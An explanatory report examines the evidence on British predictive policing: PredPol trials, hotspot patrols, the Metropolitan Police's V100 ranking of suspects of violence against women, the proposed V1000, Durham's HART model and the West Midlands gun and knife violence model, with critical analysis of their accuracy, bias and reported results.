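In Kent, the test covered Maidstone and Sevenoaks on 58 days between January and April 2013. For each 12-hour shift, the software and an analyst each chose 20 boxes in each district, and the researchers counted the crimes inside them. The researchers did not show patrol officers either set of boxes, so that patrols would not affect the result. The analyst spent three to four hours a day on the task and relied mainly on intelligence about where known prolific offenders lived, worked and spent time.

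The researchers made a similar comparison in the Southwest division of Los Angeles. Officers there did patrol one set of boxes each day, so the researchers scored only the set that officers were not given. They also calculated how many crimes would have fallen inside the boxes flagged by a simple map, which picked those with the most crimes in the previous seven days.

| Area | Software | Analyst | Seven-day count |
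| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maidstone, Kent | 60 of 615 crimes (9.8%) | 42 of 615 (6.8%) | 38 of 615 (6.2%) |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 39 of 576 (6.8%) | 23 of 576 (4.0%) | 20 of 576 (3.5%) |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 46 of 986 (4.7%) | 20 of 933 (2.1%) | 27 of 933 (2.9%) |

The software correctly predicted more crimes than the analyst in all three areas. In Kent it predicted 99 and the analyst predicted 65. That difference is probably too large to be due to chance, but the software was compared with only one analyst.

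The software's precision was very low, as expected with boxes this small. In Maidstone it drew about 2,300 boxes over the 58 days, and 60 crimes happened in them, so at least 97 per cent of the boxes had no crime during their shift. The same forecast scored 85 on the prediction accuracy index, compared with 3.5 in Los Angeles, mostly because Maidstone district includes so much countryside.

To test the effect on crime, the researchers ran trials in three Los Angeles divisions for a total of 510 days. Each day, a random draw decided whether officers got the software's map or the analyst's. The maps looked the same, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. They were asked to spend their free time in the boxes and could do whatever they thought useful there.

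On days with the software's map, the division had about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes officers spent patrolling the boxes. At the average level of patrol, this comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had about 58, a fall of 7.4 per cent. The estimated effect of the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

The 7.4 per cent figure is weaker evidence than a randomized controlled trial would usually provide, because the random draw decided which map officers received but not how long they spent in the boxes. On days with a lot of crime, officers answering calls have less time to patrol the boxes, so more patrol time could coincide with less crime even if the patrols prevented nothing. Going by the paper's margins of error, chance could also easily explain the difference between the software's estimated effect and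 the analysts'. The software's estimate was statistically significant and the analysts' was not, but that doesn't show that the software's effect was larger.

A simpler comparison is between crime counts on the days randomly assigned to each map. In the Foothill division, there were 346 crimes on the 62 days with the software's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the daily averages were 8.7 with the software's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. Southwest can't be compared this way because its published totals leave out some of the analyst's shifts. If the software had cut crime by an extra 4 per cent, Foothill would have had only about 14 fewer crimes on the software's days, which is too few to detect reliably. So these counts don't show that the software worked better than the analyst, although a small benefit is still possible.

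### London, Essex and Greater Manchester

The Metropolitan Police began testing crime forecasts in 2013. By late 2014 it was using three commercial products in two boroughs each and its own analysts' model in the other 26. The in-house model gave each crime from the past three weeks a weight of 3, 2 or 1 depending on its age, and spread that weight over the surrounding 250 metres, with more of it close to the crime. It then flagged the ten map squares in each borough with the highest totals.

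Bryant and colleagues, at Canterbury Christ Church University, tested all four methods in Reading and Slough rather than London because patrols there were already following the maps. For nearly three months in early 2015, each supplier forecast burglary, robbery, theft from the person and theft from vehicles separately for every eight-hour shift. The boxes in each forecast could cover just under 1 per cent of the town.

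The hit rates ranged from 8.7 to 17.7 per cent in Reading and from 4.0 to 10.1 per cent in Slough. In Reading, only the best and worst products differed by more than chance could explain, and the products did not clearly rank in the same order in both towns. Non-disclosure agreements prevented the evaluators from naming the products, so readers cannot tell from the report whether the Metropolitan Police's own model did better or worse than the ones it would have had to pay for.

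The type of crime mattered more than the choice of product:

| Crime in Reading | Range of hit rates |
| --- | --- |
| Burglary | 0–5% |
| Theft from vehicles | 1–10% |
| Robbery | 0–20% |
| Theft from the person | 13–54% |

The evaluators found that many of one product's successful forecasts of theft from the person were in and around a 90-shop shopping centre in the middle of Reading, a place any local constable could have suggested, and that just over half were at night.

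Burglary forecasts were harder to score because the timing of many burglaries was uncertain. Only 45 per cent of the burglaries in the test could be placed within a single shift, so a correct forecast might have counted as a miss. Recorded locations are also unreliable. Bryant and colleagues cite research by West Midlands Police and the University of Salford in which only 31 per cent of robberies had the correct location on record and the average error was 193 metres, more than the width of a PredPol box.

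London's officers used the maps about as little as Kent's had. In a spring 2015 survey with about 100 responses, 23 per cent said they used them every shift, and 52 per cent used them only sporadically or never. More than half thought the forecasts were inaccurate or no better than earlier methods. In interviews and questionnaires the year before, sceptical officers most often said that the boxes covered either places they already knew about or places where they found little crime. They also patrolled the familiar boxes more often and for longer, which left little opportunity to test the forecasts elsewhere.

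Oli Hutt of University College London used data from October 2014 to January 2015 to study whether the maps affected crime in Hackney, Lewisham and Southwark. He found a slight overall fall, too small to distinguish from chance.

Other forces reported better results, but with weaker evidence. Jacques (2014), in *Predictive policing cuts burglary rates*, credited PredPol with helping Essex Police to reduce house burglaries by almost 10 per cent in ten months. The article's most striking figure, a 21 per cent drop from 653 burglaries in July 2013 to 513 in July 2014, compares only two months, and burglary was already falling across England and Wales in those years. Greater Manchester Police built its own burglary map, based on the idea that burglars return to areas where they have succeeded. An article published in 2012 linked the map to a fall in burglary in Trafford. Liberty's *Predictive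 policing* also names Cheshire, Lancashire and Merseyside among the forces that had used or planned to use such maps.

### Do patrols in hotspots prevent crime?

The evidence for patrolling hotspots is much stronger than for PredPol. One of the best English trials took place in Peterborough, where Barak Ariel and colleagues randomly divided 72 hotspots into two groups. Police community support officers, who wear a uniform but have few powers of arrest, spent about 37 minutes a day in one group and 16 minutes in the other. Reported crime fell by 39 per cent in the places with more patrols relative to the others, and emergency calls fell by 20 per cent.

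The Home Office has often quoted a later trial in Southend, in which officers briefly patrolled 20 hotspots on foot on some days and not on others. Violent crime was 73.5 per cent lower on the days with patrols. Few violent offences happen in 20 small places over a few months, so the exact figure is unreliable, and a larger programme is unlikely to match it.

Bryant and colleagues found studies in which extra foot patrols reduced robbery, but no conclusive evidence that they reduced many other types of crime. A visible officer may deter a street robber but make no difference to violence inside a home. What officers do when they arrive probably matters, as well as how long they stay.

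Patrolling a hotspot probably pushes some offenders round the corner, but research has generally found that only part of the crime moves, and areas next to the hotspot often improve too. In Peterborough, the surrounding streets had less crime. One likely reason is that offenders don't know exactly where the patrol area ends. Another is that many street crimes depend on a particular place, such as a row of bars at closing time, and there may be nothing similar nearby.

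These results differ from London's, where officers on foot visited some boxes and ignored others, spent roughly 10 minutes per shift in a box, and had no measurable effect. Peterborough's hotspots, by contrast, stayed in the same places, so officers patrolled the same streets day after day, and GPS trackers recorded whether they had gone.

### What does an algorithm add to last year's map?

Supporters of predictive policing often cite the success of hotspot patrols, but most trials of these patrols chose their hotspots by counting past crimes. In a Philadelphia experiment, for example, researchers ranked places by the number of crimes over the previous three years, giving more weight to recent years. Crime was 23 per cent lower in the hotspots that received foot patrols than in those that did not. This is good evidence for patrols and for simple maps, but it doesn't show whether a more complicated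 forecast would have picked better places.

To find that out, a force would have to compare the algorithm with a map of last year's crimes, flagging the same amount of land with each and sending the same patrols to both. None of the British trials described here did this.

Mohler and colleagues came closest, but they compared the software with analysts and with maps of crimes from the previous three and seven days. Those are weak benchmarks, because hotspots drawn from so few days of data move constantly. The Los Angeles analysts also tended to focus on the latest crimes, and in the Southwest division the analyst did no better than a simple seven-day count would have.

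The software, by contrast, used a full year of crimes to estimate each box's background rate. Its choices were also very stable. In Southwest, 97 per cent of its boxes were in the same places the next day, and 62 per cent were still there a month later. Much of its advantage may therefore have come from using a longer period of data, which a one-year heat map would also have done. Mohler and colleagues cite other studies in which statistical models were more accurate than standard hotspot maps, so the extra calculations may improve accuracy. But the trial didn't include a one-year map, though it would have been an easy and obvious addition, so no one can tell how many of the 99 crimes caught in Kent the simplest method would also have caught.

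The Home Office's hexagon map of past knife crime avoids this problem because it has no algorithm to justify. It is also closer than PredPol was to the maps used in the successful patrol trials. But its hexagons are more than four times the size of PredPol's boxes, and officers will still have to find the right places within them and patrol there.

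## How do police rank the men they consider most dangerous to women?

The Home Office's knife crime map counts past offences, and officers who patrol by it assume that more offences will happen in the same places. The Metropolitan Police applies similar reasoning to people. Every month it adds up the harm that each suspect in London has allegedly done to women and girls over the past year, and ranks the suspects by their totals. Men in the top 100 can go onto a list called V100, which the force has used since June 2023. V1000, which Sir Andy Marsh proposed in January 2026, would extend the idea to all of England and Wales and use AI to choose the men.

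V100 itself "does not use any Artificial Intelligence", according to the Metropolitan Police's assessment of the project's privacy risks, *Data Protection Impact Assessment for VAWG 100 project* (2023). VAWG stands for violence against women and girls. Anyone with the crime reports and a list of scores could do the calculation on paper. The allegations don't need to have led to a charge or conviction.

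### From crime report to score

A man enters the ranking if he is 18 or over and at least two crime reports from the past 365 days name him as a suspect. The reports must concern offences on different dates against women or girls aged ten or over. The offences include rape, domestic abuse, stalking, forced marriage, trafficking and online harassment. Women can appear in the full ranking, but staff remove them before drawing up the working list because the commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, set up the project to tackle male violence.

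The two-report rule keeps a man accused of a single rape out of the ranking but lets in a man accused of two minor assaults. Detectives should be investigating the rape anyway, and the force wants V100 to find repeat offenders. But the rule also means V100 can't find a man whose victims don't know his name. To show why it needs the list, the force cites John Worboys, a London taxi driver who drugged and assaulted passengers for years. Many of his victims could not have named him, so V100 might well have missed him too.

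Software scores each report using the *Cambridge Crime Harm Index*, which Lawrence Sherman and two colleagues published in 2016. The index weights each offence by the number of days in prison that sentencing guidelines give as a starting point, before a judge adjusts for the details of the case. An ordinary crime count would give a rape and a stolen bicycle equal weight. The index counts a rape as 1,825 days, or five years, and a common assault, such as a slap or shove that causes little or no injury, as one day.

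The software adds up each man's scores. Here are two invented men with real index values:

| | Man A | Man B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allegations in the past year | One rape, one common assault | Twenty common assaults |
| Score | 1,825 + 1 = 1,826 | 20 × 1 = 20 |

Man B would have to face about five allegations of assault a day for a year to catch up with man A. Most people would agree that rape is far worse than a shove. But twenty assaults may be part of a long campaign of control over one woman, and the total doesn't show whether the violence is getting worse. The total also depends on how officers classified each incident. A serious attack recorded as a common assault adds only one day. During the force's consultations, a national police group working on violence against women called the index imperfect for this purpose but the best tool available.

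Even man A might not make the list. In an early ranking of about 35,000 suspects, half had scores of 11 days or less, while some of the top 100 had more than 10,000 days. A score of 10,000 days takes six allegations of rape or two of murder. The most serious allegation against 92 per cent of the men in the top 100 was rape or murder.

The force describes the top 100 as "thousands of times more dangerous" than most of the others. This is misleading because the ratio compares recommended prison terms for alleged crimes. A man who scores 10,000 is not a thousand times as likely to attack someone next month as a man who scores 10.

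Whether V100 predicts anything depends partly on wording. In 2025, someone asked the Metropolitan Police what data it used "to predict or identify suspects". The force replied, in *Freedom of information request reference no: 01.FOI.25.047606*, that "we need to use the word identify not predict", and that it used only crime reports from its own records and those of the City of London Police. Yet in its equality assessment, *VAWG 100* (2024), it wrote that it wanted a list of the offenders "most likely to commit" serious crimes against women and children. The score describes the past, but the force uses it to decide whose future crimes to prevent, so in practice it serves as a simple forecast that the men accused of the most harm last year will do the most harm next year.

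### What staff check before officers act

Two teams at headquarters check the top 100 each month for duplicate records and other errors. Local intelligence officers write a profile of each new man. Senior detectives and specialists then meet twice, once to discuss whether to remove anyone from the list and once to choose tactics and assign each man to a local team. They assign about 15 men in a typical month. They had assigned 450 by 20 October 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Freedom of information request reference no: 01.FOI.25.047631*.

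Staff can remove a man from the V100 list, but they can't add one based on intelligence or a hunch. So an officer's prejudice can't put someone on the list directly, although it can affect how the officer records the original crime or which men staff remove.

The checks matter because the software counts every allegation as if it were true. When local teams rehearsed the process, they found a man on the list because of an alleged murder, although the police had since charged someone else with it. Staff exclude an offence if a court acquits the man or investigators establish that the accusation was malicious, and they take him off the list if his remaining score is too low. There seems to be no such rule for allegations the police could not prove.

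The force deliberately looks beyond convictions, because counting only those would leave out many of the men it most wants to find. Few reports of rape end in a conviction, and victims of domestic abuse often withdraw because they are afraid or because the case takes so long. The force expected most V100 cases to involve investigations that were already inactive. Looking beyond convictions also means that some men on the list will be innocent, and the force doesn't know how many.

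The force rates the chance of listing an innocent man as low. It argues that better protection for victims partly offsets the harm to him, given the "high probability" that most V100 suspects will do further harm, but admits it has not yet calculated that probability. Its own data protection officer, however, identified wrongful inclusion as the most significant risk when signing off the assessment in September 2025, more than two years after V100 began. The officer gave the example of false accusations in an acrimonious divorce and recommended an evaluation to find out whether anyone had been wrongly included.

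Police do not tell the men that they have been ranked. Officers may go back to earlier victims, but they often start with what the police call an Achilles heel, an offence such as theft or drug dealing that is easier to prove. A man in custody can't threaten his victims as easily, so some of them may feel safe enough to give evidence.

Being on the list also sets off a series of searches. One unit compares a man's custody photographs with images from other investigations. Another compares his car's movements, recorded by number-plate cameras, with the locations of unsolved sexual offences. The force sends the names to Europol, the European Union's police agency, to see whether other countries know of the men. It also adds a note to the Police National Computer asking any officer who meets the man to report the encounter. The note doesn't mention violence against women, because at least one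 local council can read the database and staff feared that councils might refuse him housing.

The Metropolitan Police nevertheless maintains that V100 "causes no increases in intrusion". It argues that officers need a lawful reason for each step, and that the list only helps them choose whom to investigate. This is a fair defence of the arrests but a less convincing one of the searches, most of which start because the man is on the list.

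The assessment is also inconsistent about what happens to everyone else in the ranking. In one passage the force plans to store the full list of about 35,000 people each month, but in others it promises to keep no archive and never to put the full data in a separate file. Over 99 per cent of those people will never be discussed at a V100 meeting. The force does promise to share the top names only with people who need them, unlike "previous lists", which probably means the Gangs Violence Matrix, its discredited database of suspected gang members.

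### Why the force accepts an ethnic imbalance

Victims and witnesses in London name non-white suspects more often than white ones, relative to their shares of the population. In its equality assessment, the Metropolitan Police acknowledges that this imbalance will "recycle into the VAWG 100" and that black men especially will be over-represented. It also says many crimes are missing from the records because victims are ashamed or afraid to report them and some officers don't take them seriously. It adds that a witness's prejudice may influence whether they call the police.

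The force accepted the imbalance for several reasons. The ranking uses only age, sex and alleged offences, not officers' opinions, which could add further bias. Officers still need lawful grounds to arrest anyone. In at least 80 per cent of the crime reports, victims or witnesses identified the suspect. The force argued in its privacy assessment that it could even out the numbers only by discounting some victims' accusations, which would leave women who accuse men from minority groups with less protection.

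This last argument is strong. A list based on drug searches would partly reflect where officers chose to search, but most V100 records begin with a woman reporting that a man she can name has hurt her. The feedback loop is weaker too. Arresting a listed man for dealing drugs doesn't raise his V100 score, because only offences against women and girls count. A loop could still form when officers go back to his former partners and record new allegations, but some of those would be real crimes the police had missed.

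The force is less convincing when it says there is "no reason to expect" the top 100 to have a different ethnic mix from the rest of the ranking. Ranking by seriousness could change the mix a good deal if, for example, the police classify similar incidents differently depending on who the suspect is. The force collects the figures every month, so it could check by comparing the two groups. The published assessment refers to a December 2024 breakdown by ethnicity but doesn't include the numbers.

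When the force consulted groups about the project in 2023, the London Policing Ethics Panel supported it but asked the force to measure any bias, guard against staff trusting the ranking too much, and commission an independent evaluation. A network within the Black Police Association asked what the force would do about disproportionate numbers in some boroughs. Liberty, now a prominent critic of predictive policing, told the force in September 2023 that V100 was outside its own remit.

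Young men are also more likely to be on the list, because the ranking ignores everything before the past year and young people commit more crime. Several of the force's area commanders objected that the one-year limit can also miss dangerous men who have been in prison. A man released after three years may have no recent allegations, and so no score, however dangerous he was when he went in. The force partly deals with this by keeping the files of men sentenced to between six months and four years ready to reopen. It closes a case for good if the man gets four years or more.

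### Convictions, charges and court orders

By March 2025, police had charged 126 V100 suspects with 574 offences, and courts had convicted more than 100 men, according to BBC News' *Data helps Met convict 100 men who targeted women*. McCaffrey puts the figures at 193 people and 2,395 offences by November 2025. The number of people rose by about half, while the average number of offences per person rose from fewer than five to more than 12. Officers may have found many more crimes once victims felt safe to talk, or the force may have changed what it counted.

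The 200th conviction came in April 2026. In June, the Metropolitan Police reported in *Met cuts harm against women by London's most dangerous men by more than half* that the prison sentences totalled over 676 years, an average of about 3.4 years per conviction. Officers had also obtained 157 court orders, such as stalking protection orders, which can ban a man from contacting a woman or going near her home.

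These are substantial results, and some of the men had committed appalling crimes. But the results don't show how precise the list is, since a man jailed for theft may or may not have committed the rape that put him on V100. They also don't show what difference the list made, because the police would have caught some of these men without it. Rowley claimed that V100 had "doubled the arrest likelihood" for the most dangerous offenders. Jacques (2025), in *Commissioner welcomes government announcement on V100 style tactics*, quotes the claim but doesn't explain what the force compared.

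### Did V100 cut harm by 54 per cent?

The force's June announcement mainly reported a study by a University of Pennsylvania professor, who examined the harm done by more than 25,000 offenders over nearly two years. Men V100 had targeted did 54 per cent less harm than predicted, and committed 53 per cent less violence. After six months, the reductions were 50 per cent for harm and 44 per cent for violence. Police Professional's *Met's V100 cuts VAWG harm by half, study finds* (2026) called the research independent.

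The 54 per cent figure depends on the predicted rates, but the force did not explain how the professor calculated them, or name the professor. No public copy of the study had come to light by early December 2026, and without it outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall is due to V100. At least two other things could produce a large fall.

One is regression to the mean, the tendency of anything picked for being extreme to be less extreme the next time. If 1,000 men each have a one in ten chance of facing a rape allegation in any year, about 100 of them will face one in the first year. If the police put those 100 on a list and then do nothing, only about ten of them will face another allegation in the second year, so the harm they do will have fallen by about 90 per cent.

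Real suspects differ, and some will attack women year after year, so the natural fall would be smaller than this. But V100 should be especially prone to it because it picks men for their worst year. One rape also counts for more than 1,800 common assaults, so a single allegation can raise a man's score sharply, and the score can drop just as fast when the year ends.

A good prediction allows for this. The professor could have taken men whom V100 did not target, measured how much harm they did after an equally bad year, and used that as the predicted rate. The study may have made a comparison of this kind, because the force had assigned only about 450 men to officers by October 2025, so most of the 25,000 people in the study must have been outside the programme. The comparison would still be difficult, because the men with the highest scores are the ones on the list, which leaves few similar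 men outside it.

The best comparison group is the men ranked just below the cut-off for V100. The man ranked 101st is probably about as dangerous as the man ranked 100th, but only the man ranked 100th is eligible. The comparison would be fair because there is no particular reason for drawing the line at 100 rather than 101. If the men just above the line went on to do much less harm than those just below it, that would be good evidence that the programme works. Because so few men are near the line each month, the evaluation would need several years of data.

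Prison is the other possible explanation. If the police locked up half the men on the list for the whole period and the rest carried on as before, the harm on the streets would fall by about 50 per cent. The share actually locked up may have been close to half. If the force went on assigning about 15 men a month, the 200 convictions by April 2026 amounted to around 40 per cent of the men it had targeted. Not all of those convicted will have gone to prison, but other men will have been in custody awaiting trial.

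Women are safer while a violent man is in prison, so this would still be a success if V100 put him there. But some of the men were already in prison when they reached the top 100, and the force has an arrangement with London's prisons to keep track of them. Others would have gone to prison without V100. To find out whether V100 changes the behaviour of men who remain free, the professor would need to count their offences per day spent free, a figure the force's announcement doesn't give.

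If the study measured harm by crime reports, as V100 does, its results could also be biased in either direction. The Metropolitan Police warned in its privacy assessment that a suspect might threaten his victims when officers reopen a case. If he frightens them into silence, his recorded harm falls. Recorded harm could also rise, because victims who come to trust the police will report more.

Another of the force's figures doesn't match its description of the programme. The force says that the 10 per cent of offenders "identified within the programme each month" do more harm than all the rest combined, but also that its analysts run almost 60,000 people through the system to find 100, which is less than 0.2 per cent. The 10 per cent is probably the top tenth of the people in the study, few of whom V100 ever targeted. Harm is probably very concentrated, though the index exaggerates this by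 giving so much weight to the rarest crimes.

V100 has helped put some very dangerous men in prison, and it may well have prevented serious crimes. Readers can't rely much on the 54 per cent figure until the study is public.

### From V100 to V1000

Plans to copy V100 nationally predate the Marsh interview. In October 2023, when Yvette Cooper was shadow home secretary, her office told the Metropolitan Police that she would announce Labour's intention to look at the idea. In September 2024, when Cooper was Home Secretary, the UK government promised in *Top perpetrators of VAWG targeted under new national strategy* to take a national approach, using "advanced data analysis and algorithms" to target the worst offenders.

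The December 2025 strategy on violence against women and girls made the promise a little more specific by committing the UK government to expand data-driven schemes like V100. It described these schemes as using "advanced analytics", though the methods are adding up and sorting. The accompanying action plan makes the new National Centre for Violence Against Women and Girls and Public Protection responsible for getting forces to adopt them. The centre has £13.1 million from the Home Office for its first year. The commitment includes no deadline, no number of men to target and no mention of a single national list.

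A month later, Marsh told The Telegraph that it was "far from uncommon" for these men to move from one woman to another, and that cases against them were hard to win in court. He now proposed using AI "predictive tools" to find the 1,000 most dangerous.

By early December 2026, no announcement of a budget, an owner or a start date for V1000 had been found. The first threat assessment from the national centre (NCVPP), *Violence Against Women & Girls and Public Protection Strategic Threat Risk Assessment* (2026), names repeat perpetrators as one of five critical threats. In the foreword, the centre's director gives several examples of progress, including video calls for victims and new protection orders, but a national version of V100 is not among them.

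The simplest way to build V1000 would be to run the V100 calculation on every force's records. If a man attacks one woman in London and another in Kent, each force may hold only one report, so he would appear on neither force's list, but a calculation using both reports could rank him. The Metropolitan Police was already working in 2025 on adding other forces' crime reports to V100. But forces differ in how thoroughly they record crime, so some men might rank higher on a national list partly because their local force keeps better records.

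V100 takes its weights from sentencing guidelines and gives every rape the same weight. A predictive model would be a bigger change because it would learn its weights from old cases. Its developers would take several years of records, note which suspects went on to commit a serious offence, and use software to find which details had been most common among them beforehand. These might include a recent separation, a breach of a court order, or assaults that were becoming more frequent.

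The two methods could rank the same men in opposite orders. Suppose a model estimated that man A, accused of one rape and one assault, had a 4 per cent chance of committing a rape in the next year, and that man B, accused of twenty assaults, had a 10 per cent chance. These percentages are invented. Multiplying each by the 1,825 days for rape gives the harm to expect:

| | Man A | Man B |
| --- | --- | --- |
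| V100 score (past harm) | 1,826 | 20 |
| Chance of a rape next year | 4% | 10% |
| Expected harm next year | 73 | 182.5 |

V100 ranks man A far above man B, but the model ranks man B first. If the model is right, officers who follow V100 are watching the less dangerous man.

The Metropolitan Police seems to have regarded V100 as a stopgap for something like this. Its equality assessment mentions a separate project, using academic research and algorithms "to better predict offending", that would take longer to develop. The force also uses a second ranking, Operation Bassano, to prioritise people at risk of committing sexual harm, a wider group than V100's.

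Many forces also rank domestic abusers with a formula that combines how recent, frequent and serious their offences are. The University of Manchester's *Police struggle to identify the riskiest domestic abuse perpetrators* reports that most of these lists contain hundreds or thousands of people, and that men with very similar histories appear near the top, in the middle and at the bottom. The researchers want police to look at a man's whole record instead, including officers' notes from each incident.

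A University of Liverpool team is testing whether software can do that, with Cheshire and Merseyside police. The project began in July 2026 and should finish in July 2027. According to the College of Policing's *Testing the use of advanced data analytics on large-scale police data*, the team will train several kinds of model, including language models, on officers' notes as well as the figures that forces already use. It will then test the models on records they haven't seen, measure how often they miss dangerous men or wrongly flag others, and compare them with the present method. V100's published assessments don't include these error rates.

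Officers' notes could contain details that V100 does not use, such as a threat to kill or a child hiding upstairs, but they also contain officers' opinions. If an officer doubted a woman's story and wrote that she was drunk or "uncooperative", a model trained on the notes might rate the man as less dangerous. The Liverpool team plans to look for such language and correct for it.

Mistakes would also be harder to correct. When a V100 allegation turns out to be false, staff subtract its score and can see at once whether the man still belongs on the list. Staff may not be able to tell so easily with a model trained on thousands of pages of notes, and removing one false report might barely change his score.

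## What happened when British authorities used machine learning to score people?

A V1000 built with machine learning would follow earlier British attempts to train software on old records and use it to pick out dangerous people. Police in Durham, the West Midlands and Avon and Somerset have built models that do this, and in December 2025 the Ministry of Justice published a study of a similar one. Marsh was chief constable of Avon and Somerset while that force was building its models.

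### Durham: 509 votes on every suspect

In mid-2016 Durham Constabulary installed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) in its custody suites, where officers decide whether to charge, bail or release the people they have arrested. Geoffrey Barnes, a criminologist at the University of Cambridge, built it with the force. For each suspect, HART made one of three forecasts about the next two years:

- high risk: a serious offence, such as murder, wounding, robbery or a sexual offence
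- moderate risk: an offence, but not a serious one
- low risk: no offence

The forecast helped custody officers decide whom to offer Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that suspects could complete instead of facing prosecution. Durham intended Checkpoint for the moderate-risk group, so a suspect with a high-risk forecast could lose the chance to avoid a criminal record, though the officer made the final decision.

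HART was trained on about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012 and used 34 predictors. Most of them concerned the suspect's history of offending, according to the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*. Others included the suspect's age, where they lived, and the number of intelligence reports about them.

The model was a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of questions, such as whether the suspect is under 25 and whether the police arrested him in the past year, and each path through the questions ends in one of the three forecasts. The software built 509 trees, each from a different random sample of the records and a random selection of the predictors. The trees therefore made different mistakes, many of which cancelled out when the software counted each tree's forecast as a vote. The forecast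 with the most votes won, even without a majority. If 200 trees forecast high risk, 180 moderate and 129 low, the software classed the suspect as high risk with 39 per cent of the votes.

Developers can also design a random forest to avoid some errors more than others, usually by giving each tree extra examples of the people they least want to miss. For Durham, the worst error was a low-risk forecast for someone who then committed a serious offence, so the force chose to make that error rare and accepted more false positives in return. A force has to decide how many harmless suspects it is willing to treat as dangerous to avoid missing one who is, and the data can't settle that.

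Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, tested HART on 14,882 custody records from 2013, which the model had not seen, and checked what each suspect did over the following two years. Sheena Urwin was the force's head of criminal justice, and Barnes supervised her thesis, so this was not an independent test. For every 1,000 arrests, the results were:

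| Forecast | Serious offence | Other offence | No offence | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High risk | 63 | 100 | 22 | 185 |
| Moderate risk | 49 | 325 | 136 | 510 |
| Low risk | 7 | 58 | 240 | 305 |
| Total | 119 | 483 | 398 | 1,000 |

HART was right about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent if it had forecast "moderate" for everyone. The weighting worked, as only 7 in every 1,000 suspects were forecast to be low risk and then committed a serious offence.

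The high-risk forecasts were much weaker. Only 34 per cent of them were correct, and they identified 53 per cent of the suspects who turned out to be high-risk. The estimates when Barnes built the model were 49 and 73 per cent. Accuracy usually falls somewhat when a model is used on new records, and Urwin points out that offending was changing, with a steep rise in recorded sexual offences. But Durham would always be using the model on suspects from later years than those in its training data.

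The BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reported much higher accuracy, at 98 per cent for low-risk forecasts and 88 per cent for high-risk ones. Both figures can be worked out from Urwin's results, but only with a generous definition of "accurate". The 98 per cent is the share of low-risk suspects who committed no serious offence, but more than a fifth of low-risk suspects did commit some offence. The 88 per cent is the share of high-risk suspects who committed any offence, however minor, compared with 60 per cent of everyone arrested.

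The line between high and moderate risk mattered most for Checkpoint. If Durham had used HART in 2013, 122 of every 1,000 arrests would have produced a high-risk forecast for someone who went on to commit no serious offence. Another 49 would have produced a moderate-risk forecast for someone who later committed one.

Critics concentrated on the two of the 34 predictors that depended on where the suspect lived. One was the first part of the postcode, and the other was a category from Mosaic, a marketing product in which the credit-checking company Experian sorts neighbourhoods and households into types. Best Practice AI, a website that collects examples of AI in use, lists family composition, occupation and names linked to ethnicity among the information behind the Experian profiles. Those details could affect Durham's forecasts without Durham seeing them, because they helped to decide which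 type a suspect's address belonged to.

HART's developers replied that a postcode affected a forecast only in combination with many other predictors. This is true of any random forest, but it doesn't answer the objection. Two men with identical criminal records could still get different forecasts because one lived on a poorer estate. If police patrolled that estate more, they could also create a feedback loop. The team later planned to remove one of the two address predictors.

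Meanwhile, the force was testing whether HART's forecasts were more accurate than those of its own officers. In autumn 2016 custody officers had to record their forecasts without seeing the model's, and did so in about 80 per cent of cases. The results took years because the researchers had to wait to see whether the suspects offended. Thompson (2022) reported in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* that over a two-year pilot HART was only slightly more accurate overall than the officers.

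By then Durham had stopped using it. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) gives its period of use as 2016 to 2021. The force does not appear to have published a detailed explanation. Upkeep is a likely reason, since the model would have needed regular rebuilding with newer records, for only a small improvement on the judgement of officers who were needed anyway.

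### The West Midlands model that lost its accuracy

The National Data Analytics Solution was more ambitious. West Midlands Police led it, the Home Office paid for it, and seven other forces and the National Crime Agency took part. One of its first models was designed to predict who would commit a first serious violent offence with a gun or knife within two years. It scored everyone the police had on record, including people who had never been violent.

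A good deal is known about this model because West Midlands Police had to explain it to an ethics committee of academics, lawyers and others, whose papers the local police and crime commissioner (PCC) publishes. According to West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019), the model used crime reports, intelligence, custody records and data on organised crime groups. The team turned these into three kinds of predictor:

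- counts of past events, such as how often someone had committed an offence, been a victim or appeared in an intelligence report
- measures of how closely the text of police reports resembled language about guns and knives
- a person's links to people charged with serious violence

The team left out race and location, but a teenager could still get a higher score because he had been stabbed or because his cousin had been charged. The team saw little threat to privacy because the police already held all the data, but the model was meant to turn those scattered records into a new claim about what someone would do.

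The score was supposed to help the police and their partners, including health and education services, offer support before anyone got hurt. In November 2019 the team described the model as nearly ready for use. It believed that, of the 100 people the model ranked as highest risk in each area, 54 in the West Midlands and 74 in West Yorkshire would go on to commit such an offence. That would have been extraordinary accuracy for a rare crime that none of them had committed before.

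The reported precision was also wrong. Within months the team found a mistake in its code, and it admitted in West Midlands PCC's *National Data Analytics Solution Submission to the WMP Ethics Committee July 2020* (2020) that the true precision was "significantly lower". The team deserves credit for finding the error before any officer used the scores. But an internal technical review had already missed it, and the independent evaluation that the team considered critical was still being planned.

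West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee* (2020) records the ethics committee's comments from that spring and the replies to them. One member called the error a "stark reminder" that a bad model could lead to sanctions against people on no reasonable basis. Another asked why the team was already looking for a new version of the question before working out why the first had failed. The committee suggested that police records may not contain enough information about what makes people violent. The team replied that it would have made every effort to avoid coercive action based on the software alone.

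By July the team had found that the model did better if it predicted any serious violence, not just first offences with a gun or knife. This task was easier because it included people with a violent past, whom the police were more likely to know about. Precision was still lower than the team had once believed. The team now proposed using the scores mainly to narrow down lists that forces already kept.

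To show how this might work, the team reconstructed a list of 65 people from Project Guardian, the West Midlands force's operation against knife crime, using old records:

| | People | Committed serious violence within two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the police list | 65 | 24 (37%) |
| On the police list and flagged by the model | 29 | 13 (45%) |
| On the police list but not flagged | 36 | 11 (31%) |

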